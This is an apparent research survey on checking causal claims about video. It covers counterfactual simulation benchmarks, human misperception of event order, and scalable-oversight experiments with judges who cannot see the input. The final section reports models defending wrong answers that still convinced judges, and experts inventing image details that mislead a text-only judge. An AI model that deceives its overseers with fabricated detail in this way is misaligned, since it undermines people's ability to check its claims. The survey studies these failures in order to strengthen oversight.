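With many recordings of the same procedure, an overseer can test some enabling claims without relying on anybody's opinion. The aim is a prerequisite graph, which shows for each step which other steps have to come first. Suppose a factory has 200 recordings of mechanics replacing a belt:

- In 30 recordings, the mechanic doesn't wipe the pulley, and the new belt runs normally.
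- In some recordings, the mechanic fetches the new belt before removing the cover, and in others afterwards.
- In all 200, the mechanic removes the cover before the old belt.
- In all 200, the mechanic signs a logbook before starting.

The first group shows that wiping the pulley isn't required for the belt to run. A single such recording would be enough, provided the mechanic really skipped the step. The second group shows that the mechanic can fetch the belt and remove the cover in either order.

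The last two findings look the same in the data, but the cover physically blocks the belt, while the logbook is a company rule. A program that learned only from these recordings could not tell the two apart, because nobody filmed a mechanic who left the cover on or ignored the logbook, just as nobody filmed the warehouse without the brush. More recordings from the same factory may not help, since all its mechanics follow the same rule, but a recording from a factory without logbooks would help.

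Whether a skipped step did any harm also depends on what counts as harm. Suppose 12 of the 200 mechanics didn't cut the power, and all of them replaced the belt without injury. The graph would correctly show that cutting the power isn't required to replace a belt. An overseer who concluded that leaving the power on is safe would make a dangerous mistake, because an accident that happens once in a thousand jobs probably won't appear in 12.

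A clip is not enough to confirm that somebody skipped a step, because the mechanic may have wiped the pulley out of view or before the recording began, or a colleague may have cut the power at the main switch. To accept that nobody did the step, the overseer has to watch everything from the start of the job to the point where the step would have mattered, or trust a model's report that it found nothing.

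The overseer's findings are also about the procedure in general, while Claim 3 is about one box on one shelf. If another recording shows a box falling from a rack with its strap fastened, then boxes can fall without anyone releasing a strap, but the box in Claim 3 may still have needed the release to fall.

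## Simulated scenes where the alternative outcome is known

Suppose the warehouse existed only in a physics engine, a program that computes how objects move and collide. A programmer could save the starting state, run the simulation and see the box fall, then delete the forklift and run it again from the same state. The second run would show whether the box still falls without the forklift, which the recording of the real warehouse cannot.

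Yi, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *CLEVRER*, built a benchmark from such simulations. Its 20,000 videos each show five seconds of cubes, spheres and cylinders moving over a flat tabletop and colliding. A program wrote more than 300,000 questions of four types:

- **Descriptive:** How many metal objects are moving when the video ends?
- **Explanatory:** Which objects or events are responsible for this collision?
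- **Predictive:** What will happen next?
- **Counterfactual:** Without the gray object, which events would happen?

The answers come from the simulator's records, not annotators. For predictive questions, the engine simulates seven seconds and the video shows only the first five. For counterfactual questions, the scene has to run again without the object. *PhysMind* (2026) explains that removing an object can also change later collisions, so deleting its own collisions from the record isn't enough. Suppose a red ball knocks a blue one aside, and a green ball then rolls through the empty spot. Without the red ball, the green ball hits the blue one, a collision missing from the original record.

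### The scores, then and now

The original results are now out of date. MAC (V+), the best of the existing methods that Yi and colleagues adapted, answered 86.4% of the descriptive questions correctly and 25.1% of the counterfactual ones. Their own system, NS-DR, which uses a learned model of how objects move, scored 88.1% and 42.2%.

Part of that drop comes from the scoring. A descriptive question has a one-word answer, but a counterfactual question has up to four options, and the model must judge all of them correctly. MAC (V+) was right on 63.5% of single options, where guessing gets 50%. A model that judged each option independently with 63.5% accuracy would get all four right 16% of the time.

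*Asking the World* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) reports more recent results on 1,000 of the videos. The table shows the percentage of questions answered with every option right. *PhysMind* and ATW, Zeng and colleagues' system, both reconstruct the scene as a simulation and run it.

| | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 7.2 | 25.4 | 9.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash without the video | 27.0 | 24.7 | 10.1 |
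| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.3 | 42.7 | 16.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.9 | 61.8 | 25.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.2 | 85.7 | 51.3 |
| *PhysMind* | 77.0 | 67.0 | 70.6 |
| ATW | 83.9 | 88.6 | 75.2 |

GPT-5.5 received only eight frames per video, so its scores may understate what it can do. Even so, it answered about half of the counterfactual questions correctly without running a simulator.

ATW uses Gemini 3 Flash to decide what to model and which experiments to run. On a smaller set of 100 scenes, Zeng and colleagues gave the same model the objects' outlines, tracks and positions but no simulator. It answered 9.7% of the counterfactual questions correctly, about what guessing would achieve, so the more detailed record of events barely helped it work out what would have happened otherwise. When the system also built and ran a simulation, the figure rose to 70.8%.

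Citing evidence seems to help little for the same reason. *Does the Model Use What It Cites?* (2026) describes small models trained on CLEVRER to write out their reasoning with boxes around the objects they mention. These models did better on descriptive questions than a model rewarded only for correct answers, about as well on explanatory ones, and worse on predictive and counterfactual ones. Their boxes were fairly accurate, but a box can only mark where an object was, so it can't show where the object would have gone in a counterfactual scene.

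Higher scores after training also don't prove that a model has learned to use the video. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* trained models with rewards for correct answers and retested them on counterfactual CLEVRER questions. Qwen3-VL-4B gained 19 points with the video and 20 points without it. Qwen3-VL-8B gained 4.8 points with the video, too few to distinguish from chance, and 10.5 points without it. The models may have learned the answer format or which answers are common.

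### "Would have happened" and "responsible for"

CLEVRER derives its explanatory answers from links between events in a video, not from a second run of the simulation. It links two events if they involve the same object and one comes right before the other. An event is "responsible for" every later event it reaches through these links. An object is responsible for an event if it took part in that event or in any event responsible for it.

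This rule can conflict with the simulator's result. *CLEVRER-Humans* (Mao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a rubber sphere leaves the scene. CLEVRER's answer key lists a metal sphere's presence as responsible for the exit, but the rubber sphere would have left even if the metal sphere had been absent. A model could therefore correctly answer both that the metal sphere was responsible for the exit and that removing it would not have prevented the exit.

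Mao and colleagues collected people's judgements about the same kind of video. Crowd workers first completed sentences such as "___ because the yellow cylinder collides with the purple square" for 100 videos, and each event they added became a prompt for another worker. A model trained on these sentences described events in more videos. Workers then rejected false descriptions and rated how responsible one event was for another on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 or 5 counted as causal. The collection has 1,099 videos and about 23,000 labelled relations between events.

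On 50 videos, the researchers compared people's judgements with two rules. Under the first, a simplified version of CLEVRER's rule, an earlier event counts as a cause if it shares an object with the later one. People accepted 62% of the causal pairs this rule produced. The second rule involves rerunning the scene without the objects in the earlier event, except any that also take part in the later one. People accepted 61% of its pairs.

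These figures are only a rough guide. The paper also reports that 96% of the pairs people accepted satisfied the first rule but only 62% satisfied at least one of the two, which is impossible because the second percentage can't be lower than the first. It defines the second rule as requiring that the later event still happens after the removal, presumably a slip for "no longer happens". The workers judged whether one event was "responsible for" another, which is CLEVRER's phrase, and might have answered differently if asked about "cause".

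A model can learn the rule without learning to judge as people do. ALOE, an older model trained on CLEVRER, got 98.5% of the original explanatory options right but only 54.0% of the options based on people's judgements, where guessing gets 50.7% and people got 84.5%. The new questions also use more varied language, so different ideas of causation explain only part of the drop.

In the warehouse, simulating the dry shelf would settle claim 4, that the fastened strap would have kept the box on the shelf. But the brush and the release both made a difference on the dry shelf, so simulating it would not determine which one to call "the cause". On the oily shelf, the box falls even without the brush, yet the shared-object rule would still count the brush as a cause, because the forklift touched the rack and the box fell from that rack.

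Removing an object also changes more of the scene than removing an event does. If the forklift had been propping up a bent shelf before it drove off, the box would fall early in a run without the forklift, and that run would not show what happens if the forklift misses the rack. To test claim 2, that the brush against the rack caused the fall, the programmer should keep the forklift and change only its path.

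### How CRAFT separates causing from enabling

CRAFT, the simulated benchmark by Ates and colleagues, has a rule for each causal verb. Its roughly 10,000 videos show flat, two-dimensional scenes in which objects fall, roll and collide among ramps, platforms and baskets. For each video, the program also runs the scene without each movable object in turn. It then combines these runs with the object's speed at the start. Suppose the question is whether a gray block caused a ball to enter a basket, enabled it to or prevented it:

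| Label | Ball moving at the start? | With the block | Without the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | no | enters | stays out |
| Enable | yes | enters | stays out |
| Prevent | yes | stays out | enters |

Causing and enabling therefore have the same pair of outcomes and differ only in the ball's initial motion, which Ates and colleagues treat as a sign of its "intention". The idea comes from theories of force and tendency like Wolff's, but initial speed is a crude measure of tendency because a stationary object can still tend to move, as a box pressing against a strap does.

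The label can also depend on where the video starts. Suppose the strap comes off and the box creeps towards a raised edge, which would stop it if the brush didn't shake it over. If the video starts at 0:10, the box is already moving, so the brush enables the fall. If the video starts at 0:00, the strap still holds the box in place, so the same brush causes the fall.

Ates and colleagues found that people did badly on some counterfactual questions because small changes in a scene led to very different outcomes. So they nudged every moving object slightly, ran the scenes again and dropped any question whose answer changed. This makes the remaining answers more trustworthy, but it removes the cases where a tiny error in reconstructing a scene would matter most.

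They also tested text-only models that received the question and a list of the video's main events in time order. This is close to the position of an overseer who reads only text. One of these models, based on the language model BERT, gave the following results:

| Correct answers (%) | Descriptive | Counterfactual | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 37.6 | 50.6 | 48.4 |
| Question and event list | 93.4 | 80.1 | 68.4 |
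| People watching the video | 87.5 | 83.1 | 71.3 |

An accurate list of events can evidently reveal a good deal about alternative outcomes. For example, if the list shows that a ball touched nothing, removing it would probably change nothing. But this model had trained on tens of thousands of questions from the same simulator, where every scene follows the same physics. An overseer reading about one warehouse has no comparable set of runs to learn from.

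### Rebuilding a recorded scene

The programmer of a simulated scene chooses the masses and the friction, but for a recording they have to be inferred. ATW infers them by tracking the objects, building a matching simulation, running it with many different physical settings and keeping the settings whose motion best matches the video. It then removes an object and runs the fitted simulation again.

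Errors in those settings can make the answers wrong. Zeng and colleagues compared ATW's search method with a random search, using the same simulator and the same number of trial runs. Across all question types, 82.8% of answers were correct with ATW's method and 43.5% with the random search. Gemini 3 Flash scored 35.4% when asked directly, with no simulator, so a badly fitted simulation helped only a little.

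Even a perfect fit to the video may not determine the alternative outcome. Suppose the brush jolts the shelf sideways at 5 metres per second squared, and friction can accelerate the box by at most 2. If the rack is too heavy for the box to affect the jolt, the box slides relative to the shelf at 3 metres per second squared whether it weighs 20 kilograms or 60, so both weights fit the footage equally well. With the strap fastened, the strap would have to supply the rest of the force needed to keep the box from sliding, which is 60 newtons for the lighter box and 180 for the heavier one. A worn strap that breaks at 100 newtons would hold the lighter box but not the heavier one. Claim 4 then depends on the box's weight, which can't be determined from the video but could be measured with a scale.

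A simulation can also leave out something that matters. If a worker behind the rack was about to push the box, a simulation without him would wrongly show the box staying up. To include him, the programmer must also decide what he would have done if the forklift had missed the rack, which can't be worked out from measurements of friction. The tabletop benchmarks don't have this problem because they contain no people.

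*Twin Rollouts* (2026) contrasts generated scenes, whose hidden randomness can be stored, with recorded scenes, whose hidden factors have to be inferred. A model that generates a video can save the random numbers it used and reuse them for an alternative version, so that only the chosen action differs.

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) offers a way to carry some hidden factors over without identifying them. A world model is a model that predicts how a scene will develop, often for different possible actions. The paper proves that a world model trained only on what actually happened can't, by itself, answer counterfactual questions when something hidden affected the outcome, however much data it has. Its remedy is a correction:

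estimated alternative = observed outcome + (prediction for the alternative action − prediction for the actual action)

Suppose a world model predicts that a boat will move 10 metres with its engine on and 0 metres with it off. With the engine on, the boat moves only 7 metres because a hidden current pushes it back by 3. The correction adds the predicted effect of turning the engine off to the observed movement, giving 7 + (0 − 10) = −3, so the boat would have drifted back 3 metres with the engine off. On four simulators, the correction raised R², the share of the variation in true outcomes that the estimates explain, from 38–46% to 86–96%.

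The method assumes that the action and the hidden disturbance act as separate forces, and its error can grow with the square of the time covered. It also fails where a small change produces a sudden jump in the outcome, such as when a box at the edge of a shelf either tips or stays.

Evidence from real recordings is limited. Zeng and colleagues tested ATW on 60 real videos, each with one question. ATW correctly answered 85% of the counterfactual questions about billiards, such as what would have happened without the brown ball. It scored 70% on predictions about bouncing balls and 60% on predictions about toy cars, which can be checked against the rest of the recording. If the three groups were equal in size, 85% is 17 answers out of 20. Billiards is also unusually easy to simulate, because the balls are alike, the table is flat and people rarely interfere after the shot.

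Rebuilding the scene isn't always better than answering directly. On ContPhy, a simulated benchmark with fluids, cloth and other materials, ATW rebuilt the scene and scored 63.0% on counterfactual questions, while GPT-5.5 answered directly and scored 69.5%. Zeng and colleagues warn against using their method without independent validation where safety is at stake.

### Videos of what did not happen

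Video generators could produce footage of the alternative outcome. *VOID* (2026) trains a model to remove an object from a video along with its physical effects, so that things it knocked over stay standing. The model trains on pairs of simulated videos that start from the same conditions, one with the object and one without. In some pairs, the object removed is a person handling things, simulated using recorded human movements. The model therefore learns what objects do without a person, but not what a person would have done differently.

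Researchers can check such output most directly against a second simulation. In *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested nine open video generators on 50 simulated scenes in which one collision leads to others. They deleted, moved or resized an object, or changed only its mass, and simulated each version again. Changing only the mass leaves the first frame identical. Each generator received the first frame and a text description. A good generator should change the movements that the intervention affects and no others, but the tested generators did this only weakly.

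The generators also had trouble with the original scenes. When the text described only the starting situation, the regions of movement in the generated and simulated videos overlapped by an average of 0.194 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the movement also had to happen at the right time, the overlap fell to 0.043. An overseer should therefore not treat the timing of an event in a generated alternative as a measurement.

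Tests that start from real images have no second simulation for comparison. *What-If World* (2026) uses 319 pairs of tests based on real frames from driving and robot recordings. It changes one physical factor in each pair and checks whether the outcome changes as expected. The best of nine generators scored 51.7% on the paired measure, and two videos could each be plausible without differing in the correct way. *BeyondMasks* (2026) comes closer to a direct check for object removal because it compares the edited video with a clean reference of the same scene without the object. A clean background can show whether a shadow or reflection should be gone, but not where a ball would have rolled.

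*Counterfactual World Models via Digital Twin-conditioned Video Diffusion* (2025) describes a system that helps Qwen2.5-VL answer questions by giving it the original video followed by a generated alternative. On CausalVQA, the collection of questions about real-world videos, this raised the model's score on counterfactual questions by 17.5 points, to 70.0%. The model agreed more often with the benchmark's answers, but nobody observed the alternative events in those videos either. The generated clip may have helped by showing what people would expect.

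*World Models* (2026), a survey, uses the term "counterfactual hallucination" for an alternative that is coherent but causally wrong. According to the survey, the risk is greatest when the imagined action differs sharply from those in the training data. A generated clip of the warehouse without the brush could show the box staying on a dry shelf or sliding off an oily one, and both would look like real footage. Before relying on such a clip, an overseer would need to know whether the model had treated the shelf as dry or oily, and these models don't normally report that.

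## How people judge order and cause in what they see

People wrote or corrected many of the answer keys in the benchmarks described so far, and they often make the final check of a model's claim. Psychologists have measured how people misjudge order and cause, mostly using short animations in which the experimenter controls what moves and when.

### Squares that seem to push each other

The psychologist Albert Michotte published the best-known displays in 1946. In one, a black square slides towards a stationary red square and stops when they touch. The red square immediately moves off at the same speed. Viewers see two shapes on a plain background, yet they report that the black square knocks the red one forward. Michotte called this the launching effect.

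The impression persists even when viewers know it is false. *The Arrow of Time Through the Causal Lens* (Bechlivanidis, 2015) describes a version of the display in which viewers who knew that a wooden ball could not push a circle of projected light still saw it do so. The impression is also physically wrong, because two colliding objects push on each other equally, but viewers see the force going only from the black square to the red one (White, 2025, *Michotte's research on perceptual impressions of causality*).

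Michotte found that the effect depends on timing and distance. *The psychophysics of bouncing* reports that his viewers saw a clear launch when the red square moved after a delay of up to 70 milliseconds, and a weaker one with longer delays. At 200 milliseconds, they saw two unrelated movements. At speeds below 250 millimetres per second, a gap of 20 millimetres between the squares also eliminated the effect.

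Later experimenters got very different figures. Bechlivanidis's list includes Fugelsang and Thompson, who found that 4% of viewers saw a causal link at a delay of 170 milliseconds, and Yela, who found about 30% at almost the same delay. Michotte often tested only himself and two colleagues, and used no statistics. White repeated fourteen of Michotte's experiments with 50 students in each. Their ratings of launching fell as the gap widened and rose with speed, as Michotte had claimed, but the results for delay only partly matched his.

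Earlier clips can also change a viewer's judgment. White cites an experiment in which people gave high causal ratings to displays with a gap or a delay, but lower ratings once they had seen a clean launch. Bechlivanidis argues that many older experiments mixed up whether one object made the other move with whether the movement looked like a proper collision. If annotators of real video behave the same way, whether they label a forklift's light contact with an object a "cause" may depend on the clips they labelled before it and on how their instructions are worded.

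In the warehouse, the box starts to fall a second after the forklift stops touching the rack, five times the delay at which Michotte's effect disappeared. So an overseer who says they "saw" the forklift bring the box down has probably inferred it. Buehner and May have shown that people accept longer delays when they think the mechanism needs time. A rack that sways before a box falls off it would be such a mechanism, but the belief that racks do this has to come from outside the clip.

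### Reporting the order that makes sense

Bechlivanidis and Lagnado (2013), in *Does the "Why" Tell Us the "When"?*, asked whether beliefs about causes can change the order in which people report events. In their first experiment, 31 people played seven rounds of a computer puzzle. The goal was to get a red rectangle into a purple box that admitted only stars. The rectangle turned into a star when a green square hit a platform. The players then watched a 2.5-second clip once, with these events in reverse order. The rectangle entered the box and became a star 160 milliseconds later, and the green square hit the platform 200 milliseconds after that.

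Of the trained players, 39% reported the order they had learned to expect and 19% the order they had been shown. Among 35 people who watched the clip without playing, the figures were 3% and 43%. The rectangle had also changed shape 100 milliseconds before the hit in every training round, so the players weren't simply repeating a familiar sequence. But fewer than half of the untrained viewers got the order right, so the clip was hard to follow, and the players may have used their beliefs to fill in what they missed.

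The second experiment dealt with part of this problem by training all 163 participants, but on different rules. One group of 40 learned that the hit caused the change of shape, then saw the shape change about 165 milliseconds before the hit. None of them reported the order correctly, while 46% of people who had learned a different rule and saw the same order reported it correctly.

*Time Reordered* (Bechlivanidis and Lagnado, 2016) used a simpler display that needed no training. Three squares stand in a row. The left square slides up to the middle one and stops, and the right one immediately moves away. The middle square starts moving 350 milliseconds later, so it can't have pushed the right one. The table gives the results, along with those of a later experiment from Bechlivanidis's thesis that used circles and a delay of 150 milliseconds.

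| What people watched | People | Put the movements in the right order (%) | Picked out the clip they had seen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three squares | 29 | 17 | – |
| The same clip without the left square | 30 | 83 | – |
| All three squares | 29 | – | 38 |
| The same clip, but the middle square never moves | 29 | – | 72 |
| Three circles, shown five times | 18 | 39 | 83 |
| Five more showings, with the questions now known | 18 | 67 | 89 |

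The middle and right squares behave identically in the first two rows, which differ only in the apparent collision at the start. Adding that collision reduced correct answers from 83% to 17%. People who saw all three squares were also confident, averaging 79 out of 100. In the third row, people chose between the clip they had just watched and a realistic collision, and most chose the collision.

Suppose a forklift reaches a rack, a box on the rack begins to tip, and the rack visibly shakes a third of a second later. The shaking comes too late to have started the tipping. But the sequence resembles the one with the three squares, so many viewers might report that the forklift shook the rack and the shaking tipped the box.

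People can also report events that never happened. Tecwyn, Bechlivanidis and colleagues (2019), in *Causality Influences Children's and Adults' Experience of Temporal Order*, showed similar clips to 813 children aged four to ten and 178 adults. They asked whether the middle object had bumped into the right one, which it never touched. In every age group, people were more likely to say yes when the clip included the left object, which appeared to start a chain of collisions.

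### Did viewers simply miss it?

A rival explanation is that the right square, which moves first, may draw viewers' attention, so they miss the middle square and guess a sensible order afterwards. Bechlivanidis and Lagnado tested this with the clip in which the middle square never moves. Since 72% of viewers could tell that clip from a realistic collision, the researchers concluded that people notice whether the middle square moves. But it is easier to notice that a square moved than when it started, so viewers may still have missed the timing.

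In *Human Vision Reconstructs Time to Satisfy Causal Constraints*, Bechlivanidis, Buehner and colleagues (2022) asked 607 adults across three studies to indicate when each of the two movements happened. The supposed cause seemed to happen earlier than it did, and the supposed effect later, even when people paid full attention and watched repeatedly. The researchers argue that causality alters what people see, and that a later memory error can't explain the result.

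Annotators write down the same wrong label whether they misperceive the order or misremember it, so the distinction hardly matters for a benchmark. It does matter for the remedy, because replaying a clip should help people who missed something. In the experiment with circles, 61% still gave the wrong order after five showings. By then most people could recognise the clip, but 9 of the 15 who did got the order wrong. These nine seem to have noticed something odd but not what it was.

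Asking about order in advance may help more. After five further showings, when people knew the questions, 67% were right, though with only 18 people the improvement could be chance. In another of Bechlivanidis's experiments, 65 people watched twelve varied clips and gave the order after each one. Of those whose first clip conflicted with the causal order, 71% got it wrong, but from the second clip on most people were right. He notes that the question may have made people doubt that one object pushed the other, which would also weaken the effect.

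The effect has not appeared in some experiments, so believing that one event causes another is evidently not always enough to produce it. Bechlivanidis taught two groups, of 14 and 9 people, that one shape turning red makes nearby shapes turn red. When he then reversed the order, 93% of the first group and 67% of the second reported the new order correctly. *Causal Context Presented in Subsequent Event Modifies the Perceived Timing of Cause* (2017) found reordering with moving objects but not with colour changes, although most participants could describe the causal link between the colours.

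All these displays are simple animations with delays of less than half a second. In pilot tests with the colliding squares, the effect was no weaker at 500 milliseconds, but longer delays were hard to test because the right square would leave the screen. The results therefore give little reason to doubt a person who reports that a box fell one second after a forklift touched the rack, but more reason to doubt a report about which of two movements began first within the same half second.

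### Taking what came first as the cause

People also infer cause from order. In six clips in the first colour experiment, a circle turned red 50 milliseconds before a square, and 10 of the 14 participants concluded that the circle had made the square change.

In an experiment Bechlivanidis describes, Lagnado and Sloman told people that a virus had spread between four connected computers and could stay hidden for varying lengths of time. The order in which symptoms appeared was therefore a poor guide to which computer had infected which. Participants also saw which computers tended to be infected together, which was better evidence. Most still chose a path of infection that matched the order of the symptoms.

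This reliance on order could affect causal labels more than the visual illusion does, because it doesn't require events to be a fraction of a second apart. MECD's annotators work from events listed in time order. If they rely on order as these participants did, they will mark some events as causes merely because they came shortly before others. Nobody has shown that they do, and MECD's low share of causal pairs outside its selected videos suggests that people can also judge that one event did not cause another.

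### Imagining the path not taken

People judge causes partly by contact and timing. *Thinking Structurally* reports robust evidence that they also apply something like the but-for test to physical events, everyday events and social problems.

Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues turned this idea into the counterfactual simulation model, in which a viewer runs a rough physics simulation in the head. They showed people clips of colliding balls and tracked their eye movements. People looked along the path one ball would have taken if the other had not hit it, although nothing was there to see. The surer they were that the outcome would have been different without the collision, the higher their causal ratings were.

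Suppose a white ball strikes a red ball, which then rolls through a gate. The model predicts that viewers will call the white ball the cause if the red ball was clearly going to miss, and will say the white ball made no difference if the red ball was already heading for the middle of the gate. If the red ball was heading for the gatepost, viewers can't be sure whether it would have gone through, and the model predicts a rating in between.

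Eye movements are good evidence that people imagine the alternative, but they can't show that people imagine it correctly. A ball on a flat table usually keeps going in a straight line, but for claim 2, that the brush caused the fall, what viewers imagine depends on whether they assume the shelf is dry or oily. They may be quite sure either way.

A yes-or-no label also discards the doubt in such ratings. If four out of five annotators each think it slightly more likely than not that the box would have stayed up, a majority vote records the brush as a cause and doesn't show that they were nearly undecided. Ratings like the five-point scale in *CLEVRER-Humans* keep this information if the benchmark publishes them without reducing them to "causal" and "not causal".

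### Slow motion and intent

Slowing a video down can help an overseer check the order of two fast events, but it can also bias their judgment of what somebody meant to do, such as whether a worker released a strap on purpose. Caruso, Burns and Converse (2016) found that people who watched a violent act in slow motion judged it more intentional than people who watched it at normal speed. They suggested that slowing the video makes the person acting seem to have had more time to think.

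*The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* (2018) reports a similar pattern in football. Referees who saw fouls in slow motion were more likely to choose a harsher penalty, on a scale from no card to a red card, and the effect was clear for high-impact tackles. The paper also suggests that slow motion disrupts the normal perception of cause and effect, but this hypothesis can't be tested using the penalties referees chose.

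In a later study, however, *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?* (2020), elite officials' scores for the intent behind fouls did not differ significantly between slow motion and normal speed. The two football studies can both be right, because a referee can find a tackle more dangerous in slow motion without finding it more deliberate. The 2020 study limits its conclusion to highly trained officials, and an overseer reviewing a warehouse accident is probably more like an ordinary viewer.

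The rules for video referees at the time allowed slow motion for judging the point of contact, such as whether a hand touched the ball, but not for judging intent. The 2020 study suggests relaxing that restriction. The restriction still seems sensible for an overseer without an official's training, who can slow the clip down to see whether the strap came loose before the box moved, then watch at normal speed before deciding whether the worker meant to release the strap.

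Timestamps can correct a mistaken idea of how long something took. If a worker's hand is on the buckle for one second and the video plays at quarter speed, the viewer sees it there for four seconds. According to *Time and video speed perception* (2025), slow motion affects people's estimates of how long the original event lasted. The original start and end times give the true duration, but reading them may not remove the impression that the act was deliberate.

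### When several annotators make the same mistake

Benchmark designers often have several people label each video and use the majority answer. This works well when people make different mistakes, but 83% of viewers made the same mistake about the three squares. If five such viewers voted independently, the majority would be wrong about 96% of the time, so adding annotators would make the label more likely to be wrong. Discarding low-confidence answers would not help either, because the people who were wrong were mostly confident.

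High agreement is therefore weak evidence that a label is right when the events look like a familiar chain of causes. A model may have the same bias, as the tests by Ahn and colleagues suggest, and a person who expects the usual order may confirm the model's answer without checking it properly, so the second judgment may add little evidence.

A still frame gives a better check. For 350 milliseconds of the three-square clip, the right square has left its place and the middle one hasn't moved. A viewer who pauses there can see which moved first without relying on an impression of the whole sequence. About ten frames show this at 30 frames per second, but at one frame per second there is only a 35% chance that any frame does. An overseer who doubts an order that depends on a fraction of a second should therefore ask for the original footage instead of the frames the model received.

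Showing each event in a separate clip might also weaken the illusion, because the viewer would no longer see an apparent chain of collisions. The improvement when the left square was absent suggests this, but the researchers removed an object rather than splitting the clip. Separate clips would also hide any movement between them. When the order is hard to judge, the overseer would do better to step through one continuous clip frame by frame, looking for each object's first visible movement.

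## Experiments with judges who cannot see the input

A blind judge has to decide between answers about an image or video without seeing it. A model that reads only text is in this position, as is a person who has only a written account of an accident video. Neither can pause the video to check which of two objects moved first. Researchers have tried to help such judges by having better-informed models argue in front of them. The debates described here concern texts, puzzles and still images. A 2026 test uses video, but its judge reads a list of events instead of an argument.

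### Debate and consultancy

In a debate, two models defend opposing answers and a judge picks one after reading both sides. In consultancy, one model argues for an answer and the judge can question it. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, hoping that two equally able debaters would expose each other's mistakes well enough for a less able judge to choose correctly.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate and consultancy on nine tasks. In three of them, the judge had to answer a question about an article it couldn't read. The debaters could read the article and quote from it, and a program checked that each quoted passage appeared there. Most of the judges did better after a debate than after a consultancy or with no help. The weakest, Gemma 7B, did no better after a debate than with no help. Every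 judge did best when it read the article itself, which helped even a weak judge more than a debate between two stronger models did.

In the main experiments, the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues also looked separately at cases in which the consultant defended the answer it would have chosen itself. That answer was right for 88% of the questions about articles, but the judge was about as easily convinced when it was wrong. An overseer who hears one model explain why a box fell faces much the same problem. When an opponent argued for the other answer, judges rejected far more of the consultant's wrong choices, but also more of its right ones.

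One of the nine tasks used images, but the judge could see them, so it isn't evidence about blind judges.

### Two models argue about a picture

In *Debating for Better Reasoning*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) used a judge that could not see the image. The judge was a text-only language model with 32 billion parameters, and the experts were four open vision-language models with about seven billion each. The researchers took questions from three collections, covering perception, visual mathematics and college subjects, and kept those on which two experts disagreed. Each expert then defended its answer for two rounds. The judge read the arguments and a description of the image from each expert.

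The table shows the percentage of disputed questions answered correctly, first by the expert alone and then by the judge.

| Expert | Alone | Judge after consultancy | Judge after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B-O | 30.7 | 46.5 | 59.3 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 37.7 | 51.7 | 58.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 45.2 | 55.3 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.0 | 59.9 | 60.5 |

Much of the rise from 30.7% to 59.3% for Molmo-7B-O, the weakest expert, may come from the quality of its opponents. Just under half of the debates were about yes-or-no questions, where one of two disagreeing models must be right. If every question had been yes-or-no, a judge could have scored 69.3% by always siding against Molmo-7B-O.

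Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a fairer baseline. A user who already knew it was the best of the four could accept its answers without debate and be right on 55.0% of the disputes. Debate raised this to 60.5%, but consultancy with Qwen2.5-VL alone reached 59.9%, so having an opponent added only 0.6 points. The judge is also more than four times the size of the experts, and a good description of a diagram can be enough to solve a maths problem, so the judge's own reasoning may explain part of the gain.

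Debate's clearer advantage was that the experts' success in convincing the judge was roughly in line with their accuracy. In consultancy, three of the four experts convinced the judge much more often than they were right.

Adhikari and Lapata warn that an eloquent model can mislead the judge by describing things that aren't in the image. Their judge checks each argument against the same expert's description, but an expert passes that check if it invents the same detail in both. The judge's instructions also tell it to treat detailed premises as more credible. In a dispute about the warehouse, "the mast struck the second upright and the whole shelf shook" would seem more credible than "the forklift touched the rack", even if the shelf never shook.

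### Would it help to let the judge look?

Adhikari and Lapata suggest giving the judge partial access to the picture as a next step, but Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, found that models acting as judges hardly use the images they receive. The judges compared two answers to a question about an image, and their accuracy was how often they preferred the same answer as people did. Removing the image lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 66.5% to 65.5% on one benchmark, and no judge lost as much as five points on either of the two benchmarks.

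In one example, a judge compares two answers to a question about the name of a park. One correctly says that the image doesn't show the name, and the other invents a name and claims it is carved on a bench. The judge picks the invented name, although the same model says that the name can't be determined when asked the question directly. Zou and colleagues call this informativeness bias. GPT-4o's accuracy was 59 points lower when people preferred the less informative answer than when they preferred the more informative one. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gap was 41 points. Longer answers tend to be more informative, but the gaps were still 45 and 34 points when the answers were equally long.

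The bias grew when the researchers removed the image, which makes it a particular concern for judges who cannot see the input. An honest answer about the warehouse might be that the frames don't show what made the box fall, but a judge with this bias would prefer a detailed story about the forklift.

Zou and colleagues reduced the bias by having the judge first use the image to correct the errors in both answers, then compare each answer with the corrected version. This raised accuracy by up to 9.8 points, but a judge that can't see the image can't make those corrections.

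An overseer can test whether a judge uses the image by changing the image while keeping the text the same. For example, a line of reasoning might include the claim that a bar in a chart is at 60 when the chart shows 40. The overseer edits the bar to 60, which makes the claim true, and checks whether the judge's verdict changes. The score is the share of verdicts that change after such edits minus the share that change after a harmless re-encoding of the image, so a judge that cannot see the image scores zero.

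Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, show that a sighted judge can also score zero. It may have read the original bar correctly and missed the edit, for instance because it expected the old value. They therefore add a detection test on the unedited image, in which the judge has to rate a correct line of reasoning above one with a false visual detail. If both are equally plausible as text, a blind judge succeeds at most half the time. Under the paper's assumptions, the share of details a judge can read in the original image but misses after the edit is:

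missed edits = detection rate − grounding score − changes after re-encoding

On 22 science questions, Llama-3.2-Vision detected every false detail but had a grounding score of zero. An auditor who ran only the editing test would have rejected a judge that was using the images. Across nine judges and four datasets, six of the 36 results had a grounding score below 0.2 and a detection rate above 0.5. Two of those six come from samples of 22 questions or fewer. All the tests use still images with artificial errors in a single detail. The newest judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, did best on average, with a grounding score of 0.70 and a detection rate of 0.87.

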